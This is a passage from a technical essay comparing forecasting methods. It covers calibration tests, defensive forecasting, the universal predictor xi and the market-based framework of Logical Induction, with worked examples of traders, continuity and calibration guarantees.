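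The quality of the forecasts depends on the tests they have to pass. Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast matches the frequency of 1s. Perdomo and Recht show that forecasting 0 first, and then always forecasting the previous bit, keeps the difference to at most $1/T$ after $T$ steps. On the sequence 010101 and so on, this method passes the test almost perfectly, but every forecast after the first is completely certain and wrong, so its log loss is infinite.

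Stronger tests give better forecasts, but the user has to choose the tests. $\xi$ passes every computable continuous test and also has bounded regret against every hypothesis in its class. Someone who needs only calibration can use defensive forecasting without the oracle.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) extends the gambling approach to mathematical statements. A logical inductor is a program that gives each statement a price between 0 and 1 every day, while another program slowly lists theorems. Traders buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if a statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

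For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each one. The prices therefore have to reflect any pattern in the theorems that an efficient trader can use, often long before a proof appears.

This work also used sleeping experts. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* describes an algorithm from November 2015 whose hypotheses could abstain from giving probabilities to some statements, and notes that it was close to logical induction.

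Continuity is again essential, so logical induction requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance the market. Because orders must change continuously, a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

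A logical inductor's calibration guarantee is weaker than $\xi$'s because it may have to price many statements before it learns whether earlier ones were true. For example, the statements might come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each group either all true or all false. If nobody can efficiently predict which, 50 cents is a reasonable price for each statement. But the proportion of true statements keeps swinging up and down forever instead of settling at 50%, because each new group is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

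In such cases, *Logical Induction* guarantees only that the average error returns arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. It proves convergence when an efficient program can determine whether each statement in the average is true before the next one must be priced. $\xi$ always has this feedback, because it receives each bit before forecasting the next. If the same groups appeared as bits in a sequence, every bit after the first in its group would be a copy, and $\xi$'s total loss on the copies would be bounded.

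The main advantage of a logical inductor over $\xi$ is that it is computable, but *Logical Induction* gives no general bound on how long the inductor's prices take to become accurate.
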